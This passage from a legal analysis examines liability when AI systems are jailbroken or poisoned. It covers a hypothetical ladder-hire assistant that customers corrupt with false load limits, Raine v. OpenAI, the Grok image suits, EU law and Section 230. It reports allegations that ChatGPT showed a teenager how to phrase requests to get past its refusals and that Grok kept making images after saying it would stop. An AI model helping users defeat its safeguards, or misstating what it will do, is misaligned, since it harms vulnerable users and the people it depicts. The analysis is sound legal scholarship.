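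A load limit looks more like a chart than a book about mushrooms, because it is a technical figure and the customer acted on it without further thought. Sharkey doubts that so much should depend on such comparisons, and notes that an AI system has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom. She would have courts consider whether a company mass-produces the technology and exposes many people to its risks. On that approach, ChatGPT is a product, while a model that a supplier has tuned to one law firm's files may be closer to a service.

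Learning makes it harder to decide whether a system is a product. Sharkey reports that one California state court refused to apply product liability to social media platforms, partly because each user's experience differed and the law assumes that a product is "a static thing". A federal court in the same state examined the platforms feature by feature and held that endless feeds and the lack of screen-time limits, among other things, were enough like tangible products to count as products.

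The federal approach suits claims about corruption because the customer can challenge the rule that lets 20 accounts rewrite a safety figure, which is an engineering choice, without challenging the sentence about 200 kg, which is arguably speech. A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, allowing product claims over a companion chatbot to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. OpenAI, however, has denied in the Florida State University litigation that ChatGPT is a product.

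The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modified a system could be held liable as if it were the developer.

The ladder customer can avoid this problem. The ladder is certainly a product, and the firm used the assistant to tell customers how to use it, so a court could treat the false figure as a bad instruction for a sound ladder. American product liability generally extends to companies that hire out goods commercially.

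### The cut gate and the meat grinder

Makers must design for foreseeable misuse, which is use that goes against the instructions but that they should expect, such as standing on a chair or driving above the speed limit. But New York's courts have treated misuse differently when somebody alters the product itself.

Gerald Robinson, 17, operated a plastic moulding machine for a company called Plastic Jewel. PastPaperHero's study guide *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Div. of Package Mach. Co* describes his case. Reed-Prentice had sold the machine in 1965 with a safety gate that kept workers' hands out of the mould. Plastic Jewel cut a 6-by-14-inch hole in the gate so it could feed a nylon cord through continuously. In October 1971 Robinson reached through the hole and the machine injured his hand. American workers usually can't sue their employers over accidents at work, which is one reason so many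 of these cases are against the maker.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, Reed-Prentice. Chief Judge Cooke held that a maker is not liable, in negligence or strict liability, when someone substantially modifies a product after it has left the maker's "possession and control" and the change causes the injury, even if the change was foreseeable. The result was hard on Robinson because, according to a dissenting opinion, Reed-Prentice had the strongest reason to know how its customer intended to misuse the machine.

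Five years later, in *Lovelace v. Ametek, Inc* (1985), a lower court relied on the decision to reject the idea that manufacturers must make their machines fail-safe. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, has since limited the decision. In one case, the manufacturer of a forklift truck had designed its overhead guard to come off. The court distinguished this from cutting a hole in a gate, and left a jury to decide whether the forklift had been reasonably safe as sold. In 2014 the court considered a post hole digger whose owner had removed a plastic safety shield after years of use had damaged it beyond repair. It allowed the injured person's claim that the shield was badly designed. These decisions treat destroying a sound safeguard differently from losing one that was always likely to come off.

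A maker may also have to warn users of a danger even when it doesn't have to provide a safer design. Luis Liriano, another 17-year-old, lost his right hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder at the shop where he worked. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard but no label telling people to keep it on, and somebody at the shop had removed it. Hobart knew that many buyers removed the guards, and in 1962 it started putting warnings on its grinders. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), New York's highest court held that a failure-to-warn claim can survive even when the rule in *Robinson* would defeat a design claim. A maker can't prevent every alteration, but it is well placed to learn what its customers do to its machines, and a label costs very little.

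When the case went back to the federal courts, Hobart argued that a meat grinder's danger is obvious. The appeals court replied that a warning can also tell a worker that a guard exists and that nobody has to use the machine without one. The same reasoning applies to corrupted assistants. Everybody knows that chatbots make mistakes, but hardly any of the tool-hire firm's customers know that other customers can change the load limits. A line under each answer telling people to trust the label on the ladder would have been useful.

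Sharkey thinks that makers' duties after a sale suit AI well. In her view, a developer that tested its model before release and recorded its efforts still can't ignore risks that emerge once people use it. She relies partly on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a bare-metal turbine could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that another company added. She takes the decision to mean that a maker can be liable for later additions it had reason to know about. That reading is a little generous, since the ruling was about maritime law and covered products that needed the dangerous part to work. Most chatbots don't need lies to work, but the comparison is closer than it first looks for the ladder assistant, which has nothing to learn from without customers' claims.

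A deployer of a hosted system shouldn't be able to rely on warnings for long. Hobart had no practical way to fit new guards to old grinders across the country, so a label was the best it could do, but the tool-hire firm could correct its assistant for every customer in an afternoon. Warnings also don't protect outsiders, such as the people killed at Florida State University, who had no reason to read any notice that OpenAI might have shown the man accused of shooting them.

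### Whether a jailbreak cuts the gate

Courts will have to decide which of these machines a jailbroken chatbot resembles. Developers will argue that it resembles the moulding machine, because the model refuses dangerous requests and the user, knowing what the refusal is for, deliberately defeats it to get what the product would otherwise withhold. The *Robinson* court feared that any other rule would make manufacturers pay for practically every injury involving their products. That fear is more reasonable for chatbots than for moulding machines, because users can enter any sentence they can think of, and no developer has shown that its safeguards will withstand them all.

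An injured person will compare the refusal to a guard that falls off when someone leans on it. Plastic Jewel cut into the gate and changed the machine for everybody who used it, whereas a jailbreaker leaves the model unchanged, and the next user meets the same refusal. The jailbreaker only types into a box that the developer provided for that purpose, which is the ordinary way to operate the product. In addition, *Robinson* covers only changes made after a product has left its maker's possession and control. Reed-Prentice had sold its machine six years before the accident, but a hosted chatbot never leaves the company's computers.

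The loose guard seems the better comparison for a hosted chatbot, mainly because of this last point. Accepting it only removes a special defence. The court would still consider whether the safeguard was a reasonable design, so the developer wouldn't be liable for every jailbreak. A refusal that gives way when a user asks twice is a poor design, but one that took an expert six weeks to get past may have been as good as anyone could expect.

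The comparison changes with open-weight models. Someone who retrains a downloaded model to remove its refusals has altered the product outside the developer's control, so *Robinson* fits almost perfectly. The injured person's best reply comes from the forklift case. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people can strip the safeguards from such a model within minutes, so the developer arguably chose to supply it with a removable guard. Whether that was reasonable depends on what the developer could have done before release and on how much good the open model does.

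The ladder assistant differs from both machines. The 40 account holders changed it in a way that affected the next customer, so the firm can say that they modified its product. But the firm built the mechanism they used and kept control of the assistant throughout. The firm also had no safeguard for them to destroy, so it shouldn't benefit from a defence meant for makers whose safeguards somebody has destroyed.

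### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known dispute over a defeated safeguard is the lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, claiming among other things that ChatGPT was defectively designed and had inadequate warnings. OpenAI responded in a November 2025 court filing that any harm was due, at least in part, to his "misuse" of the product, including unauthorised and unforeseeable use. Its terms prohibited people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited all users from bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

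The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also alleges that the chatbot itself showed how to get around its safeguards, by indicating what sort of explanation would get it to answer questions it had refused.

According to OpenAI, Adam was a manipulating user. He was also the victim and a vulnerable minor, and nothing he typed made ChatGPT worse for anybody else. The moral case against the 40 account holders was that they endangered a stranger by lying. Adam did not do that, so calling his conduct "misuse" implies much less blame than it would in their case.

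The claim that the misuse was unforeseeable is the weakest part of the defence. A company writes a rule about under-18s because it expects them to try to use its chatbot, and trains the chatbot to respond carefully to talk of suicide because it expects distressed people to raise the subject. A clause in the terms of use does little to stop a teenager from using the product. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In this respect they resemble the plastic shield on the digger, which failed through use rather than sabotage.

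OpenAI's stronger points concern causation and design. If ChatGPT did urge him to get help that many times, the safeguard worked at least some of the time, and his parents will need to show that a feasible alternative would have made a difference. OpenAI says the complaint quotes his chats selectively, so the full record will matter a great deal. Its answer sets out what it intends to prove and is not a court finding.

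More such suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated complaints that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026, and several private complaints. In the same week Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three new cases in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI could raise the misuse defence in many of these cases, but courts may be less inclined to accept it in those involving children.

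### The perfection tax

Developers have a reason to worry about how courts treat failed safeguards, which Mark Geistfeld explains in his July 2026 article, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, summarized in the ALI Adviser. Geistfeld is a law professor at New York University and leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The third Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the maker's intended design, and treats malfunctions the same way. Geistfeld argues that this definition works for physical goods but not for AI.

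An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when its sensors register certain physical triggers. If it does so and the passenger is hurt anyway, the airbag has not malfunctioned. Developers usually define an AI safeguard by its goal, such as "filter harmful content", so any harmful content that gets through departs from what they intended. Under the Restatement's definition, that would be a malfunction, and the developer would be strictly liable however careful it had been. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

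In the ladder example, the more careful firm could face the stricter liability. Suppose a rival hire firm instructs its assistant never to give a false load limit and adds a decent filter, but attackers find an ingenious way past it and someone falls. The rival would be strictly liable because its safeguard didn't achieve its stated goal. The original firm, which has no safeguard, could at least make the customer prove a design defect, so a cautious lawyer might advise the rival to remove the instruction.

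Geistfeld proposes returning to what he regards as the original meaning of section 402A, a kind of warranty that a product won't perform more dangerously than consumers expect. Adequately warned consumers don't expect all risk to be eliminated, so a jailbreak or a planted falsehood wouldn't automatically count as a malfunction.

He is right that one failure shouldn't prove a defect, but it is less certain that courts would ever impose the tax. A judge could decide that the developer intended the filter it built, including the error rate it measured in testing. A filter that missed something would then be working as designed, like the airbag. The remedy also relies heavily on expectations, which fall as chatbots misbehave, and on warnings, which bystanders never see. For deliberate corruption, comparing the product with a feasible alternative design seems safer. This test protects the rival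 firm, which had done what it reasonably could, and still holds the firm that did nothing liable.

### The European directive

The European Union has already answered several questions that American courts are still arguing about. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and its maker is liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

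Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any ability to continue learning after release and relevant cybersecurity requirements. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, companies that build products able to start behaving in unforeseen ways should remain liable for any harm that results. Miller and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about Tay on moral grounds.

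The final text gives foreseeable misuse a smaller role than lawmakers first proposed. The 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, required courts to consider "the reasonably foreseeable use and misuse of the product", but the final article mentions only use. A recital adds that this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Another recital refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and a coordinated attack hardly fits either description.

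This may matter less than it seems, because the customer who fell was using the assistant as intended when asking about a ladder. The account holders' lies fall under a different article, under which a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act helps cause the damage. The recital gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The firm therefore can't reduce what it owes the customer by blaming the 40 account holders, though it may be able to recover money from them afterwards under national law.

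The injured person still has to show that the product was defective. A successful attack isn't enough to prove this, because the vulnerability must have made the product less safe than the public was entitled to expect. But the directive makes proof easier. A court can order the firm to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the firm refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Victims may therefore not have to trace where a learning system picked up a behaviour, which Scherer had worried nobody would be able to do.

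Control after release also counts against the deployer. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It can't do so if the cause was software within its control, and control includes the ability to send updates or consent to other people's modifications. The tool-hire firm can update its assistant whenever it likes, and it consented to customers' changes when it built the 20-account rule. So it can't escape liability by showing that the assistant was sound when it launched.

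European Union law gives makers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while they controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the firm itself knew. Published research on poisoning rules out this defence in the ladder case, but a developer facing an entirely new kind of attack might succeed with it. Member states may remove the defence for some products.

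Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. A business that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and sells the result would therefore probably be liable for it. The 40 account holders wouldn't count as manufacturers, because the firm controlled the assistant and they never supplied it to anyone. The customer would have to sue them under ordinary national law. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

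Continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. The recitals treat the altered product as newly placed on the market when the change occurs. An assistant that the firm launched in 2025 might therefore come under the new rules because of a lie it learned in 2027, if doubling a load limit is a substantial modification. No court has decided how large a change must be to qualify.

Much of the harm described in this report falls outside the directive, which covers death, physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost personal data. Insults like Tay's would not normally qualify, nor would a poisoned shopping recommendation that costs a million people a few cents each. The firm will also point to a recital under which information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective merely because its health column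 gave the time for leaving horseradish on the skin in hours instead of minutes.

The firm will argue that the 200 kg figure is information, like the advice in a newspaper's health column. The customer should reply that the assistant is software and that the harm came from how it learns. Users can change the assistant's answers overnight, whereas a newspaper's readers can't rewrite its health column. On balance the customer's argument looks better, but the claim that the figure is only information is the firm's best chance of avoiding liability under the directive.

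The victim's own fault can still reduce or cancel an award. If the ladder had a label with the correct limit, the firm will argue that the customer was at fault for ignoring it. In a European case like *Raine*, a company could make a similar argument about a user who got round its safeguards, though the directive also requires courts to consider the needs of the product's intended users. The directive doesn't allow the company to use its terms to limit its liability to an injured person.

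### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in certain products (European Commission, *Article 15*). Makers must design these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities and alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, makers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning, they must reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible.

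These rules cover less than they appear to. Under the Act, a feedback loop occurs when a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The 40 account holders entered falsehoods of their own, so this was a poisoning attack. It is also unclear whether they were unauthorised, since the firm invited every customer to chat with the assistant and set it up to learn from what they said. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

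The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the rules, to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety legislation. A tool-hire assistant probably isn't high-risk. Where Article 15 applies, it will strengthen claims under the liability directive, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

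The same regulation deals more directly with defeated safeguards, but only for one narrow subject. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any other system for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, "without requiring significant technical modification", if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Providers must take account of foreseeable ways around those safeguards, and correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

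Under the ban, a provider must plan for users who use prompts to get around a model's refusals, but is much less responsible when somebody rebuilds the model to remove them. Safeguards can be adequate without being perfect if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make the prohibited output sufficiently unlikely. A court could sensibly use the same approach for other dangerous output, but the ban itself covers only these images and recordings.

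## Whether platform immunity covers what users make an AI say

In the United States, the tool-hire firm could also raise a defence under Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content provided by someone else. The firm would argue that the account holders provided the claim about the ladder and that its assistant only passed it on. If this defence succeeds, the customer's evidence of carelessness and bad design may not matter.

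Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to a New York decision about Prodigy, an early online service. Because Prodigy screened its message boards, the court treated it as a publisher, responsible for a libel it had missed. A service that screened nothing would have been safer. Section 230 removed that penalty for screening. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the law protected America Online even though it had allegedly been slow to remove false posts after the victim complained. So although a company's knowledge of the abuse matters a lot to its moral blame, it usually doesn't affect this defence.

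The statute also overrides conflicting state laws, as law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025). It does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

### What the statute requires

Courts often use a three-part test from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A company is protected if:

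1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information;
3. another "information content provider" provided that information.

Almost any hosted chatbot is an interactive computer service, because the term covers systems that give many users access to a server. A model that someone downloads and runs on a laptop fits the definition less well.

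A claim treats a company as a publisher if it rests on a publisher's duty, such as the duty to check or withdraw what it publishes. Libel is the standard example, but relabelling the claim as negligence doesn't avoid immunity. In *Barnes*, a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo. The court rejected her claim that Yahoo was negligent in leaving them up. It let her pursue a claim that an employee had promised to remove them, because the duty to keep a promise doesn't come from being a publisher.

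Most of the argument about AI concerns the third element. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Several people can be responsible for the same item, so even if a user was involved, the company must also show that it was not one of the creators.

A company doesn't lose Section 230 protection just because it uses AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which a California federal court applied Section 230 to the suspension of a user's account even though an AI system had allegedly picked the account. But the AI in that case only made a decision about somebody else's content, whereas a chatbot produces content itself.

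### Material contribution and neutral tools

The leading case on platforms that help create content is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. Users had to select their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children from menus, and the site used the answers to decide which listings to show them. Two housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect the site for the questions or the filtering, because it had helped to develop the allegedly illegal content. Section 230 did protect the site for what users wrote in an open comments box, where some had stated discriminatory preferences.

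Under the court's material-contribution test, a site helps develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Supplying a neutral tool isn't enough. An ordinary search engine, for example, doesn't contribute to discrimination when somebody types "white roommate" into it.

The court also discussed editing. A site that corrects the spelling in a user's libellous message keeps its protection. A site that deletes the "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a piece of art loses it, because the edit creates the libel. (Roommates.com won in the end, because the court decided four years later that housing law doesn't govern whom people choose to live with.)

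Later courts have applied the immunity broadly to platforms whose software processes what users supply. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a business owner argued that Yelp's star rating was Yelp's own statement, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed because the rating was only an average of users' ratings. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), swindlers posing as local locksmiths gave false locations, which Google's software turned into pins on a map. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the pins were still the swindlers' information.

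### The user's idea and the model's words

The case for immunity starts with the user, because a chatbot produces nothing until somebody asks. A manipulating user picks the target, supplies the harmful idea and may work hard to get past the refusals, while the model processes the request like any other. The statute's definitions include software that can "digest", "reorganize" or "translate" content, so Congress had more than passive noticeboards in mind. Its reason for protecting online services also seems to apply to chatbots. A company can't read millions of answers any more than it can read millions of posts, and if it is liable for every bad one, it will block many harmless requests to be safe.

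The argument against immunity is that the model composes the output, so the company that built and runs it is at least partly responsible for creating that output. A user can type one line and get back a page that no person wrote. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI which generates poetry goes beyond picking or digesting content and so isn't protected. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have also said it doesn't cover generative AI, although judges don't have to follow what legislators say decades later.

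The argument about volume is the best one for immunity, but it is more a reason to pass a new law than an interpretation of the existing one. It also doesn't account for how much more control a developer has than a message board, which can't influence how strangers write. A developer trains its model, gives it standing instructions and filters its answers.

If a model invents an accusation, there is no other person to name as its provider. A developer could reply that everything a model writes derives from the text it was trained on, which other people wrote. That argument is too broad, because it would protect even a libel that no user had asked for. In July 2026, Google failed to end a case over false statements attributed to its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

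One way to apply the material-contribution test is to compare the user's input with the model's output. The company has a good claim to immunity if the input already contained whatever makes the output unlawful, and a weak claim if the model added it.

### Four kinds of output

The case for immunity is strongest when an AI repeats a user's words verbatim. When a user told Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat a slur, the user wrote every word. Someone who repeats a libel is ordinarily as liable as the person who started it, but Section 230 protects online services from that liability. It shouldn't matter that the words appeared under Tay's name, because the statute bars treating a service as either the speaker or the publisher of what a user wrote. Microsoft would have had a much weaker claim to immunity for the remarks that Tay made unprompted.

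Suppose instead that a user asks for a news story about a named councillor who takes bribes, and the model invents a sum, a date and a quotation from a witness. The user made the accusation, but the model supplied the details that make it believable. A court could give the company immunity for the accusation but not for the invented details, though a jury would find it hard to decide which of them did the damage. If the user had written the whole story and asked only for better grammar, the company would be in the same position as a site that corrects spelling.

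If platform immunity covers only content that users supply, it doesn't protect developers in most jailbreaks. Someone who tricks a model into explaining how to make a poison contributes the bad intention and perhaps much ingenuity, but the dangerous information comes from the model. The effort behind the trick is good evidence that the user is to blame, but it doesn't show that the user wrote the answer.

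The ladder case is harder than it looks because the firm has a good argument. Its customers supplied the figure of 200 kg, and its assistant adopted it under a rule that applies equally to every claim. That resembles Yelp's average rating, and even more so Google's map pins, which also presented strangers' lies as facts. The customer can answer that Yelp's stars are openly a summary of users' opinions, whereas the assistant set aside the correct figure and gave the false one as the firm's own advice. This answer is fair, but a court that followed the locksmith case might well reject it.

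The customer's better argument is again that the firm hired out the ladder and owed correct instructions for it, whether or not it published anything online. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find victims, because the site could have warned her without removing or editing anyone's content. The tool-hire firm could similarly have warned customers that other customers' claims might change the load limits it gave. If the assistant applied the false limit to a second ladder that the account holders had never mentioned, the firm couldn't say they had provided that figure.

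With an edited photograph, the unlawful element is usually missing from the input. A user uploads an ordinary picture of a clothed woman and asks for one without the clothes. The injury comes from the realistic false image, which doesn't exist until the model makes it. This is close to the court's example of a site deleting the "not". The company's best reply is that the site chose that edit, while here the user did, as with any photo-editing program. But a person using an ordinary program has to do much of the editing, while a chatbot user only has to type three words. Of the four, this looks like the weakest case for immunity, and it is the one now before the courts.

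### The suits over Grok's images

In December 2024 X built Grok into its social network, at first only for paying subscribers. They could tag Grok under a post and ask it to edit the picture, and the result would appear publicly as a reply. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, image generation opened to all users a year later, and xAI restricted it again on 8 January 2026. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that a federal judge in Minnesota later cited an estimate of 3 million realistic sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The judge's order doesn't name the service, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate had published the same figures about Grok.

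Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She alleges that Grok made sexualised images of her, including one based on her as a child, and kept making them after replying that it would stop. She also claims that Grok is a defective product for which xAI is strictly liable. Baldocchi, in *Defective by Design*, treats this claim as a way around Section 230, which he says already protects platforms that offer generative AI. The statute clearly protects a site where somebody posts a fake image made elsewhere, but whether it protects the company whose software made the image is disputed, so Baldocchi overstates xAI's protection.

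A proposed class action followed in California on 23 January. The lead plaintiff had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and the next day found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, counts eleven claims, including product liability, negligence, defamation and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that xAI abandoned industry-standard safeguards and didn't test Grok properly for misuse. It also quotes Grok's published instructions, under which there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content" outside certain policies.

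The case now has four plaintiffs, and one plaintiff's claims show why it matters who made an image as well as who published it. The complaint does not allege that she uses X. She says her father altered pictures of her with Grok and did not share them on X. X can't reasonably call itself the host of images that nobody posted there, so her remaining claim is that xAI's software made them.

Children have sued separately. Three Tennessee teenagers filed a case in California in March 2026. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) identified it early on as a possible test of Section 230. By July, an amended complaint, apparently in the same case, had five child plaintiffs. Two Arkansas families sued later that month.

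On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, along with X and related companies, under consumer protection law. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), gives the fullest account. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed the risks. It wants an injunction, refunds for consumers and up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon also alleges misleading assurances, and argues that offering Grok's image generator without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice. Oregon law allows up to $25,000 per wilful violation. In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Virginia's attorney general presents the case as being on behalf of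 the millions of Virginians with X accounts, who he says were told by the company that their images were safe.

### Grok as a neutral tool

X's safety team answered the two states the same day, according to Popular AI. The team said that neither X nor Grok allows sexual material about children or explicit pictures of real people without their consent, and that users had deliberately got around the safeguards. xAI has sued one of its users over such images. In a separate case against Minnesota, xAI called its image generator, Grok Imagine, a "tool" and described its output as images and videos "that users create", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

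If users create the images, xAI looks like a service handling other people's content, which is the position it needs under Section 230. But the same description can hurt it. xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, claiming that it violated the First Amendment. Minnesota replied that a mere tool isn't speech, so the state may regulate what the tool can do. It relied on a Ninth Circuit decision, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), that protected a website by calling its features tools rather than content. Tools are also the sort of thing product liability law covers. xAI could argue that the law should treat Grok as a tool for one purpose and as speech for another, but the more the company insists that Grok is only a machine, the more likely people are to ask whether it is safe.

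Minnesota's filing also cites xAI's statements that anyone can use Grok Imagine and that the result arrives in seconds, to show the tool's danger. The statements bear on authorship too, since a tool that requires no skill does most of the creating.

It is less clear how neutral Grok was. According to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), the states argue that one mode existed for this kind of material. A service that invites unlawful content is in a worse position than one that only allows it. But nude pictures of imaginary adults are generally lawful, and Musk wrote in January that the setting was supposed to allow only those. The mode's existence therefore shows that xAI knew the model could make pictures of real people, and that its safeguards had to distinguish real people from imaginary ones, but not that xAI wanted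 such pictures.

Blame will depend partly on how users got Grok to produce the images. If they had to defeat a serious safeguard, they fully manipulated the system. But if Grok simply obeyed requests to undress people, as the California plaintiffs allege, users hardly corrupted it, and it was doing what its deployer had set it up to do.

### Rulings on where, and rulings on whether

xAI has lost several motions, but none of the reported rulings decides whether Section 230 protects it. Most concern where the cases should be heard. X's terms require users to sue in northern Texas, and xAI asked to move the California class action there, or at least to pause it during related criminal proceedings. In late September 2026 the judge refused to do either, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. In July he had let the plaintiffs keep using pseudonyms. Another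 California judge kept a different Grok case, about privacy, out of Texas because the sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

The same clause is at issue in St. Clair's case. xAI sued her in Texas, claiming she broke the terms by suing in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying" and asked the Texas court to dismiss the suit. In August xAI asked the court to let the case continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*, and the court doesn't seem to have ruled by early December. Winning on this point would give xAI a court it prefers, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible for the images.

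The Minnesota ruling came closer to the substance. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the state's ban, which carries fines of up to $500,000 per violation. He found that xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, also quotes that phrase. He left the free-speech question for later, and his reasons don't settle immunity from private claims.

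In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not a right to avoid being sued, so a company that loses an early ruling on it can't appeal at once. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that online services will have to fight long and expensive cases before they can use their protection. Masnick makes a similar complaint in *section 230*, a tag page on the blog Techdirt (Masnick and Beadon), where he says he thinks the law's main benefit was getting rid of bad cases early. They have a point about small websites, which may settle weak claims because they can't afford a trial, but SpaceX can afford one and has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from the Grok claims and others.

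### Suing over the design

Even a company that qualifies as a mere host can be liable for its own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat. The app had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and many young users believed they would earn a reward for exceeding 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply. The parents accused Snap of breaching a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which Snap could have met without changing how it handled users' messages, and Snap had created the filter itself.

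The court also warned that the parents couldn't have blamed Snap for publishing other users' posts that encouraged speeding. A design claim therefore works best when the feature itself causes the harm, and fails if the design is dangerous only because of what other people say through it. Companies try to argue that claims fall into the second category. In June 2026 Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn a verdict for a young woman whose mental health the company had harmed, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to its platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* summarises the motion).

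The Grok plaintiffs' claim fits *Lemmon* well, because the editor produced the harmful image and xAI could have designed it to block requests to undress real people while leaving every user's post up. The ladder customer's claim fits less well because, although the firm designed the 20-account rule, the rule hurt the customer only by passing on what other users had said. A judge could see this as a badly designed system or as a badly moderated message board, which is another reason for the customer to rely on the firm's duties as the supplier of the ladder.

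Virginia and Oregon have another way around Section 230, because they are suing largely over what the companies themselves said about safety. *Barnes* allowed a claim over a broken promise, and in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024) the Ninth Circuit let users sue an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask bullies but didn't. But in September 2026 a California federal judge held that Section 230 barred claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while it carried fraudulent apps, and dismissed them for now (Law360, *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). SpaceX will probably make a similar argument. The states can reply that strangers made the fraudulent apps, whereas Grok made the images. Neither the Ninth Circuit precedents nor the Google ruling binds the state courts in Richmond and Portland.

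### Liability for helping the user

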